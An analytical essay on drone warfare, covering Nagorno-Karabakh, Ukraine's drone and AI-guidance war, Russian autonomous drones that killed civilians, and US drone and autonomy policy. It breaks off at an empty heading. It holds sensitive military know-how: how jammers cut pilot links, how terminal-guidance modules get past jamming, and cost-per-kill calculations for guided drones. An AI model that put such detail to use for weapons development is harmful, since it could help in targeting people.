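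Kofman saw the war as an old lesson about weak air defences. But he thought it was new that small and middle powers could buy sensors and guided weapons for much less than the cost of an air force, and that such weapons were spreading faster than the means to stop them.

Watling and Kaushal noted that Azerbaijan, with a defence budget of under $2 billion, could hit targets accurately far behind the front, which only great powers had once seemed able to do. They saw nothing revolutionary in its plan, which resembled AirLand Battle, the American doctrine of 1982, and they did not think that any one of its weapons was transformative alone. Whelan went further and attributed the victory to the coordination of drones with artillery and electronic warfare.

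The ground fighting is the strongest evidence against Antal's account. Azerbaijan lost almost 2,800 soldiers, too many for an army that merely walked in behind its drones. Antal himself notes that the weather stayed good until the last week, which was when the battle for Shusha took place. Fog covered the town when about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers attacked it after a five-day march. They fought Armenian tanks and infantry in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, without help from drones. Infantry therefore won the battle that ended the war, although weeks of drone strikes had already weakened the defenders.

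The TB2's record elsewhere also counts against the idea that it wins wars, because its performance depended on the opposition it faced and the support it had. In Libya, air defences had shot down many TB2s. In Syria in early 2020, Turkish drones shocked government forces, but Hecht writes that the troops recovered within a day or two and retook all the ground they had lost.

Sources disagree about how well defended Armenia was, and Kofman and Whelan are more convincing than Nasereddine. Whelan explains that the Armenian air defence systems could not share information about targets, so Azerbaijan could destroy them one at a time. *The Dawn of the Loitering Munitions Era* (2021), Master Sergeant Nasereddine's prize-winning essay on a US Army blog, instead describes an integrated network under a single command, though CSIS, which it cites, describes mostly obsolete equipment. If Nasereddine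 were right, cheap drones would have beaten a proper modern defence, and every army would have reason to worry. Kofman and Whelan's account limits what can be learned from the war about attacking Russia or China.

There is good evidence, however, that drones were necessary, even if not sufficient. Azerbaijan had fought with Israeli loitering munitions in July 2020 and achieved little. According to Hecht, the only change to its arsenal before September was the TB2. This is close to a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because Azerbaijan may have used few drones in July and the later campaign was much bigger. The Armenian side also acknowledged the drones' effect. According to the Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank, the Karabakh Armenian leader Arayik Harutyunyan said after the defeat that his forces seemed to have managed to defend themselves against drones for several days.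 But as the losing leader, he had reason to blame the defeat on a weapon he could not stop.

Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have achieved what it did without drones, but that a good conventional air force would have done at least as well. He considers drones revolutionary only for those who could never afford such an air force. This seems right, though Azerbaijan was not poor by local standards. Antal estimates that it outspent Armenia six to one in the decade before the war. Drones made precise airpower cheap enough for a middling oil state, which used them to beat a weaker neighbour.

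Even the claim that the drones were cheap needs care, because sources disagree widely about the price of a Harop. Antal gives about $70,000 and Whelan about $10 million. Nasereddine puts modern versions of the related Harpy at around $300,000. The TB2's price is clearer. Whelan reports that Poland agreed to pay $67 million for six, including ground stations, weapons and training. That is roughly $11 million per aircraft, compared with some $130 million each in an American sale of larger drones to Australia.

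### Who bought TB2s?

Before the war, the TB2's foreign users were Qatar, Libya's UN-recognised government, Ukraine and, from the summer of 2020, Azerbaijan. By early 2022, Poland, Morocco, Ethiopia, Niger, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan had also bought it or agreed to, raising the number of foreign users and buyers from four to ten. Ukraine, which Whelan mentions alongside the later buyers, had ordered its first TB2s in 2019, so the war could explain at most its later purchases and its agreement to build the drone under licence.

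The war could have caused this sharp rise, given the timing. But the TB2 had already built a reputation in Syria and Libya before September 2020, so some of the six buyers might have ordered it anyway. A count of buyers cannot separate the effect of Karabakh from that of the two earlier campaigns.

The other equipment each country bought with the drone is more revealing. Morocco acquired the KORAL jamming system as well as TB2s, and commentators inferred from a 2021 arms deal with Israel that it also wanted Harops, although neither government confirmed this. That would be almost exactly the combination Azerbaijan used, and it is the best sign that a buyer was copying the Karabakh campaign. Morocco also had its own reasons to arm, including a long conflict in Western Sahara and tension with Algeria.

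Ethiopia's purchase looks more like an emergency measure. It was fighting rebels in Tigray and had TB2s in action very soon after agreeing to buy them, probably with Turkish operators. Karabakh may have affected which drone it chose, but Ethiopia would have wanted weapons in any case. Poland apparently learned from the war both to buy drones and to defend against them. It ordered TB2s, and Whelan writes that it also quickly recognised that it needed affordable defences against drones.

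### Loitering munitions and air defence

Antal wrote that the Harop and the TB2 had become "the hottest items on the international weapons market". The war may have sped up the growth of loitering munitions, but that growth had started earlier. Nasereddine cites a 2017 survey that already listed China, Turkey, South Korea, Poland and Iran among the producers, and Azerbaijan had been using the weapons since at least 2016.

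CSIS noted in December 2020 that the United States, China and Russia were already developing interceptors and jammers against drones, so a contract for such equipment in 2021 would also be weak evidence of Karabakh's influence. Kofman expected most armies to protect the tanks and guns they already had, because they are reluctant to redesign their forces around cheap, disposable weapons.

Analysts who thought Armenia had needed better protection disagreed about what kind. CSIS saw soldiers on both sides bunched together in the open and recommended better camouflage and training. Hecht thinks these measures would not have saved the Armenians, because most of the area has no tall vegetation, the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and in small woods, and troops who stay hidden cannot counterattack. He wants weapons that can shoot down drones and move with each company or battalion. An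 army could start following CSIS's advice at once and with little money, but procuring the weapons Hecht wants would take years.

The US Army had done neither by the middle of 2021, if Nasereddine is right. He found no mention of loitering munitions in its main manual on protecting forces or in its manual on air defence for combined arms units. He also wrote that its training centres did not simulate drone attacks and that its units had no air defences of their own below the level of a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers. The essay is one sergeant's opinion, not Army policy, but it identifies specific gaps in public documents, and he had no obvious reason to make the Army look unprepared. It suggests that eight months after the videos appeared, the war had led to much discussion but little new doctrine.

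### What governments did

Germany's defence minister spoke of a drone war, but the governing coalition still did not arm the country's drones. The drones' success in Karabakh made other governments want to have them, but it led Canada to restrict the supply of a component. In October 2020, during the war, its foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, suspended export permits to Turkey in a statement that Oryx cites. TB2s carried Canadian-made cameras, and the government wanted to investigate whether Azerbaijan was using them in Karabakh. Canada had already restricted arms exports to Turkey in 2019 because of its operation in Syria, so this was partly a return to an existing policy, but the timing and the stated reason both suggest that the war prompted the suspension.

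Armenia had the strongest reason to change. In June 2024 it signed a contract with France for CAESAR artillery, according to a photo caption in European Security & Defence. The CAESAR is a truck-mounted howitzer, so its crew can fire and drive away before the enemy returns fire. The purchase fits Armenia's losses in 2020, when TB2s destroyed some 130 of its towed guns. Armenia has also ordered air-defence equipment from France and India, which fits the war's main lesson more directly.

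Armenia's choice of suppliers suggests another motive. Russia, Armenia's ally, did not intervene until the truce, and Armenia's prime minister said that a Russian anti-drone jammer had not worked. Both gave Armenia good reason to look for other suppliers, whatever it thought about drones.

### From drones to autonomy

Some observers took the war as an argument for autonomous weapons. Antal noted that in most attacks a person still decides whether to strike. He expected combat to become too fast for human thought, so that people would either supervise that decision instead of making it or have no part in it. Nasereddine argued that jamming works against remotely controlled aircraft but is less useful against loitering munitions that run automatically or under on-board AI.

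Neither of them cites an attack in Karabakh in which a machine chose the target. People chose the targets, at least in the great majority of cases, and did so fast enough for Azerbaijan to win. Hecht adds that nobody used a drone swarm. The war gives some support to the argument about jamming. Russia's Polye-21 system disrupted Azerbaijani drones for four days, and according to one report, nine drones came down after flying too near a Russian base in Armenia. But Armenia started jamming late and soon stopped, so the war didn't test whether Azerbaijan's drones could keep fighting without a radio link.

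## What has the war in Ukraine shown about autonomy?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a far larger drone war than the one over Karabakh, and this time both sides jammed constantly. The war has shown that cheap drones with human pilots can cause most of the casualties along a 700-mile front. It has also shown that software can take over part of the pilot's job and sometimes choose the target. People often confuse these two findings, but the evidence about piloted drones is older and much stronger.

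### Millions of drones, most of which miss

Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million FPV drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The estimate for 2025 is four million uncrewed systems of all kinds, and Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, expected five to six million in 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported in November that Ukraine had allocated about €30 billion to buy nine million drones in 2026, though the number delivered may differ. The allocation averages about €3,300 per drone, across everything from small quadcopters to aircraft that can fly thousands of kilometres.

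Horowitz and colleagues write that drones cause 75–85% of casualties at the front. The analyst Rob Lee gave similar numbers in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*. He asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of current casualties drones caused. The most common answer was 80%, and the range was 75–95%. Lee also warned against trusting such statistics too much, because drones and artillery work together. For example, shells may destroy a line of trees so that a drone can drop a grenade on the soldiers who were hiding there. It is correct to count this as a drone casualty, even though the drone needed the artillery.

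Most drone missions nevertheless fail. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones succeed only about 10–15% of the time, and even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. Drones can still dominate the casualty figures because there are so many of them. If Ukraine had flown all 1.5 million of its 2024 FPV drones with a 12% success rate, 180,000 missions would have succeeded.

Some of the most futuristic operations were also remotely controlled. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those still working drove back to Ukrainian lines. People steered all the robots and drones remotely. To copy the attack, an army would need factories, radios and trained pilots, but not weapons that choose targets.

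### Cutting the pilot's link

An FPV pilot relies on two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and the other carrying commands to it. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies and drowns out both signals. Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200–300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off its drones too.

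Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 50 km/h travels roughly 30 to 40 metres in that time. These problems matter most at the end of the flight, when the pilot has to make the finest corrections.

With terminal guidance, software flies that last stretch. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a widely used guidance module, the TFL-1, from a camera and a small computer. CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch to lock on. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. If the pilot locks on before the drone comes within range of the local jammer, losing the link no longer matters much. Another common Ukrainian system, the VGI-9,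 can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, after which the pilot can take over again.

A drone may have little time to lock on to a target before it comes within range of a jammer. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets from 500 metres away, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a report by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. If a jammer's range is 300 metres, the drone has less than 200 metres in which to lock on, a distance it covers in about seven seconds at 100 km/h. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, which would allow much more time. Better cameras might explain some of the difference.

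Fibre-optic drones are another solution to jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The Sagger missiles of 1973 also trailed a wire. Russia began using fibre-optic drones to great effect in mid-2024. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, conclude that these drones made the existing contest between drones and jammers obsolete. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and it needs a pilot for the whole flight.

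The success of fibre-optic drones complicates the argument that jamming leads to autonomy. Jamming makes armies want drones that jammers cannot stop, and drones that choose their own targets are only one kind. In 2024 and early 2025 both armies had trouble with machine vision, so they concentrated on fibre-optic drones, which kept a person in full control through the cable.

Autonomy still has advantages over a cable. It works at long range, and it could let one operator attack several targets at once. This matters to Ukraine because it is short of soldiers, and its officers told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat. Autonomy would also help when a link fails for reasons other than jamming. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission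 that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

### From the Lancet to the Hornet

Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023. The software was supposed to store an image of the target and follow the target even if it moved. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By February, Western experts were questioning how automated the weapon was and whether it could reliably recognise objects.

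Ukraine had similar trouble. It demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, but that summer the head of a Ukrainian drone company said weak guidance algorithms were holding up development. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of that year's production. CSIS found that software could recognise targets, navigate or steer the final approach, but typically did not find, select and attack a target on its own.

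In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an imminent revolution was premature. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said terminal guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters at the front struggled with it. ISW also described a possible exception, a new type of Russian drone that reportedly selected targets itself and did not need an operator to approve the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

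AI guidance became much more common over the following year. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), it spread to large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones from 2025. In the spring of 2026, as the manufacturer's remark about fixed-wing drones had suggested, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began sustained attacks on Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Fibre was not a practical alternative to AI guidance for these drones because they flew much farther than a cable could reach.

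The best figure for the scale of this change is that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months. Rozouvan (2026) reported this for the defence publisher Janes on 2 September, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. According to Janes, the weapon's optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously.

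That works out to about 110 Hornets a day. In one quarter, Ukraine used as many Hornets as all the AI drones it had started to buy in 2024. Horowitz and colleagues put the Hornet's production cost at under $10,000, so 10,000 of them would cost less than $100 million. At the price Poland agreed to pay, $100 million would buy about nine TB2s.

The Janes figure comes from an unnamed defence source, and it counts munitions used, not targets hit. A source in the Russian security services confirmed part of the story, telling the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones flew autonomously along pre-programmed routes, while people still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets. But following a programmed route is navigation and does not require the drone to choose a target.

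Russian soldiers have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse image-recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Stripes make a truck easier for a human pilot to notice, so the soldiers probably consider the software a serious threat.

### What a better hit rate is worth

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so an army could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes the improvement as three- or fourfold, but that is true only if the earlier rate was near 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

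These figures come from interviews, some of them with sellers of guidance systems, such as The Fourth Law, that have an obvious interest in high numbers. "Success" is also a loose standard, because operators expect the drone only to arrive within a reasonable distance of the aim point. The VGI-9 will probably hit a tank, but it may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy the tank.

A simple calculation shows how much the hit rate matters. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500, a guidance module adds $100, and half of all hits destroy the target. The average number of drones needed to destroy one target is then 2 divided by the hit rate. The hit rates in the table fall within the ranges CSIS reports, but the drone's price and the share of hits that destroy the target are assumptions.

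| | Ordinary pilot | Skilled pilot | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 12% | 40% | 75% |
| Cost per drone | $500 | $500 | $600 |
| Drones per target destroyed | 16.7 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Cost per target destroyed | $8,333 | $2,500 | $1,600 |

For an ordinary pilot, guidance cuts the number of drones needed per hit by 84% and the cost per hit by about 81%. The module would be worth buying even if the manufacturers were exaggerating a great deal, because it makes the drone 20% more expensive and so pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a fifth, from 12% to 14.4%.

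The case for guidance is weaker for skilled pilots. If guided drones hit less precisely, so that only a third of their hits destroy the target, the cost rises to $2,400, almost the same as for a skilled pilot without guidance. But skilled pilots are scarce in a long war, and soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making mediocre pilots effective.

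The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. That is unrealistic if a jammer beside the target stops every radio-controlled drone. Sending 17 drones against such a target would be no better than sending one, and this is where guidance is most useful.

Accounts from users are less favorable than the CSIS figures. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, including tanks in fields. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems develops such software, said that its model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. Both claims can be true, since a model can assign high certainty to the vehicles it detects and still miss others. Finding a target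 is also harder than following one a pilot has already marked, so a high hit rate for terminal guidance is weak evidence of how well a drone would find targets on its own.

### What people still decide

On FPV drones with guidance modules like the TFL-1, the pilot still picks the target. People and computers divide the work differently on the long-range Lyutyi, which attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia. Its computer can fly parts of a route that may have more than 1,000 waypoints, but people mostly steer the final approach by hand.

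Ukraine's mid-range drones are harder to classify. According to the Defence Ministry in June 2026, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, and the onboard system then takes over. It works out its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, looks for military equipment, marks a target and steers the dive. The ministry did not mention a person approving the specific target. If no one does, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

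Ukrainian officers told CSIS that people kept control over decisions to attack and could override the software. That may still be true of many mid-range missions, but an operator can override a drone only while the link to it works, and the software is there largely because that link often fails.

Russia also relied on human target selection until recently. In the first half of 2026, the ISW researcher Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to choose the target, which the drone could then pursue. On 3 July, however, DSnews.ua (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya attack drone on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia.

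Three days later, a Russian drone with no connection to its operator selected targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026). In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition models. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. This is stronger evidence than a video of a strike, because the code shows what the software was meant to recognize. The code alone cannot show that nobody was steering, so the case also depends on the finding that the drone had no connection to its operator. Even so, this is among the clearest known cases of an autonomous weapon killing people.

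The Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN examined Russia's guidance systems in November 2026. They found that a module called Susanin, built around a computer comparable to a Raspberry Pi 4, was used in the Molniya and the larger Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. Cheap computers like this let a drone navigate by camera and follow a target an operator has chosen. More powerful ones, like the Jetson Orin, can find and classify targets. An operator is then supposed to confirm the choice, but removing that step requires no new technology.

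Molfar and AIN also explained why Russia might want to remove it. Russia has no satellite network like Starlink, so it struggles to control drones far behind the front and can mostly attack only places whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches by itself could hit moving vehicles there. They argued that even if the software were wrong a quarter of the time, Russia could make up for the errors by launching more drones.

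That is plausible in military terms, but it leaves out the harm an error can do beyond wasting a drone. An error in a city can kill civilians. Near the front it can kill the attacker's own soldiers, so both armies have a selfish reason to keep a person involved there.

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, said Ukraine had protected the capital by jamming both satellite navigation and radio control. The drones therefore fell back on their onboard targeting and struck essentially "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). The damaged buildings included four apartment blocks, the National Opera and the German embassy. The next day another jet drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least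 four people, according to vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report.

If Beskrestnov is right, jamming can make an attack less discriminate when the drone has an autonomous mode to fall back on. The pattern of damage cannot show how much was due to bad software and how much to Russian intentions, though people did choose to send these drones to a crowded city during the day. Kryzhanivska's December brief cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the daytime attacks both to frighten people and to calibrate its guidance systems.

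### Has this changed the war?

Sceptics have argued since early in the war that familiar factors explain most of what happens at the front. In May 2023 Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Times (2023) that the war resembled the First World War with some modern additions, and was "still dominated by artillery barrages and defensive trenches". The military scholar Stephen Biddle accepted that armies had to keep adapting, but in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) he saw evolution in how the war was actually fought and found the case for radical change weaker than many people assumed.

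RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains part of the deadlock. Drones, satellites and other sensors make it hard to surprise an enemy, who can see an attack forming and move forces to meet it. Ukrainian troops also routinely lay mines, which do not need AI, where they expect the Russians to advance.

O'Hanlon's description is out of date. Artillery still matters, but commanders estimate that drones now cause about four-fifths of casualties. The front can still look like 1916, but that is poor evidence that drones have changed little, because they are now a large part of the reason it is static. The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* describes a drone-controlled "kill zone" up to 25 miles deep along the whole front, in which any attempt at a major breakthrough is doomed.

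In April 2026 a paper for the Carnegie Endowment argued that the trends in Ukraine together amounted to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural change in how wars are fought. It noted that Iran's drones had also caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, which suggests the lesson applies beyond Ukraine. Biddle's emphasis on adaptation has held up better than O'Hanlon's on artillery. Ukrainian troops have adapted by advancing and resupplying more often at night, in bad weather or under trees, and by hanging nets over important roads to catch drones.

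Battlefield results give only limited support to claims of a revolution. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, equal to a square less than nine miles on a side, and continued to gain ground that spring. Horowitz and colleagues attribute these gains largely to increased drone operations, but they describe the gains as small and doubt that Ukraine's improving capabilities will make a settlement more likely.

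Autonomy can explain even less of this. Ukraine started its campaign against Russian convoys using fixed-wing drones with AI targeting only in the spring, so those drones cannot have caused the February gains. Guided FPV drones were already common and may have helped, but Ukraine was also flying more drones of every kind.

The attacks on supply lines are the best case for autonomy's military value, because they relied on AI guidance at ranges where jamming is a serious problem and a cable is impractical. Horowitz and colleagues report that some Russian supply roads that had been passable since 2022 had become unusable by June 2026, though they credit mid-range drones in general, not just AI-guided ones. Axe thought in July that AI-guided mid-range drones might prove decisive. By early December, a Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska thought that light mid-range drones, with warheads of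 up to five kilograms, could no longer disrupt logistics on either side. FPV drones and mid-range drones with warheads of 20 kilograms or more had taken over most of the attacks.

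## What did other armies change because of Ukraine?

An army that wants to learn from Ukraine can buy drones, buy software that lets weapons do more without a pilot, or reorganise so that its soldiers use both well. Buying drones is the easiest. The United States has tried all three since 2022, and its budgets and bills are public, so it is a good case for studying how far a foreign war changes a large military. It has made the most progress with cheap attack drones, although deliveries have been slow. The Pentagon has also asked for a very large sum for autonomous warfare, and Congress has so far offered a small part of it. The main reorganisation is a new command that should start work in October 2027.

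### Replicator

In August 2023, eighteen months into the war, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. Although Ukraine had made cheap drones famous by then, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, presented the programme as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

Replicator missed its target of delivering thousands of systems by August 2025, and had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. Puresource News, a small news site, reports that the programme stalled after criticism in Congress, and that the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The United States is rich and had watched Ukraine closely, so the shortfall probably had more to do with the organisational side of adoption capacity than with a lack of money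 or knowledge.

### Drone dominance

The link to Ukraine is much clearer in the next programme. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", and in July the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, followed it with an order to the armed forces. Hegseth noted that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. He also warned that America's adversaries were making millions of cheap drones a year, and he gave priority to formations in the Indo-Pacific, so China was still a motive.

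The resulting Drone Dominance Program buys one-way attack drones through four open competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly and score the companies' drones. West (2026), an official who later took charge of planning the new command, told the Senate that the program aimed to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first Gauntlet, which was to begin at Fort Benning on 18 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that eleven of them had won a share of orders for 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million, or up to $5,000 per drone. ExecutiveGov describes plans to buy 150,000 drones in a later phase and cut the price to about $3,000 each.

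These numbers are small by Ukrainian standards. Ukraine made about 4,100 FPV drones a day in 2024, a rate that would fill the first American order in roughly a week and the whole programme in about seven weeks. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through the programme and that companies had shipped fewer than 3,000, which is less than Ukraine made in a day in 2024.

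The comparison is a bit unfair, because Ukraine uses up its drones almost as fast as it makes them. A country at peace would waste money if it stockpiled millions of drones that jammers might defeat within a year. A better test is whether American factories could expand quickly and change their designs as the enemy adapts. The programme tries to copy Ukraine's frequent redesigns. Winning companies work with military test units and are supposed to revise their drones every few weeks or months instead of every few years.

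The second Gauntlet also resembles conditions in Ukraine more closely. It adds longer ranges, continuous jamming and a push for autonomy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*. In January 2026 the Marine Corps tested fibre-optic drones in California for use where radio signals are poor. Jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia towards the same two solutions, fibre-optic cables and onboard software. An army buying drones only because they were fashionable would have little reason to choose either, so interest in them is better evidence of learning than the size of the orders.

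Officials still give reasons broader than the war in Ukraine. In a statement published by the Pentagon, West justified the programme by how quickly adversaries were improving their drones, tactics and factories, which could describe Russia, China or Iran.

### The $54.6 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with about $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. For the 2027 budget year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

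Most of that money depends on an unusual procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the request into $1 billion of "discretionary" money, which Congress grants in its annual spending bills, and $53.6 billion of "mandatory" money, which the Pentagon hoped to get through a separate reconciliation bill. Such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but senators who write the spending bills already doubted in June that Congress would pass another one for defence, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*.

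By early September the full House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had backed the $1 billion, but Congress had not enacted the funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to withhold some of the group's money, and some of the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws required, evidently because lawmakers did not trust it to keep them informed.

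The Senate Appropriations Committee offered more in November. *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group and says the committee wants to pay for more of this work from the regular budget. If the $3 billion comes on top of the original $1 billion, the group would get about 7% of what the Pentagon requested, but about 18 times what it had in 2026. The bill was not yet law in early December.

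The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American military training and doctrine. This is fairly strong evidence that foreign wars influenced the funding, because the committee names a specific failing in its own country's forces. However, the committee doesn't single out Ukraine, and the threats it lists are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

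It is harder to tell how much of the money would buy autonomy. The group has "autonomous" in its name, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has a $102.5 billion category called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", but neither label shows whether a person or a machine would choose the target. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* lists more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about triple the 2026 level according to ExecutiveGov. That total also covers weapons with very different degrees of human control. The request therefore shows very high demand for uncrewed systems, but it is weaker evidence of demand for weapons that select their own targets.

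Spending on drones has not replaced spending on older kinds of weapon either. Ukraine's sea drones forced much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol and then attacked it in Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles from Ukraine. Yet the Pentagon's regular budget request included $0.38 billion for uncrewed surface vessels, $1.84 billion for a new battleship and $13.8 billion for two attack submarines. The $0.38 billion probably understates spending on sea drones, because the Autonomous Warfare Group might buy some too. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to double that amount and take $1 billion from the battleship. It justified the cut by saying the Navy did not need the money yet, so it may not have concluded that battleships were obsolete.

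### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It requires that people be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and it requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition.

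The current version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. Its content does not suggest a response to Ukraine, although it came eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the official reasons for the update were new technology, changes within the department and a changed security environment, and that the core of the policy stayed the same. Breaking Defense quoted a description of the update as "not a major policy change". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy at the Pentagon, had called the basic approach sound. There was little autonomy in Ukraine to learn from at that point, since Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet only later in 2023.

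A bigger change may come from NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of the policy after that. The stated purpose of the reviews is to keep up with advances in AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Another aim of the memorandum is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Progress in AI is thus the main official reason for the revision, although drones in Ukraine may have made the barriers seem more harmful.

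The update was due by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described it as pending, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. If it hasn't, the 2023 rules still apply.

Some lawmakers worry that the revision will go too far. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the directive's review process into law. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect data on failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision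 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of this language came from Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI, so legislators can evidently want both more autonomous weapons and stricter rules for them. The rules might be weak in practice, because the draft gives important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

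Outsiders also have trouble judging how the existing rules work. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is a stronger assurance than the directive gives, since a commander could exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing an area and a type of target, then leaving the weapon to find and strike individual targets. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to specific weapons.

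### A new command

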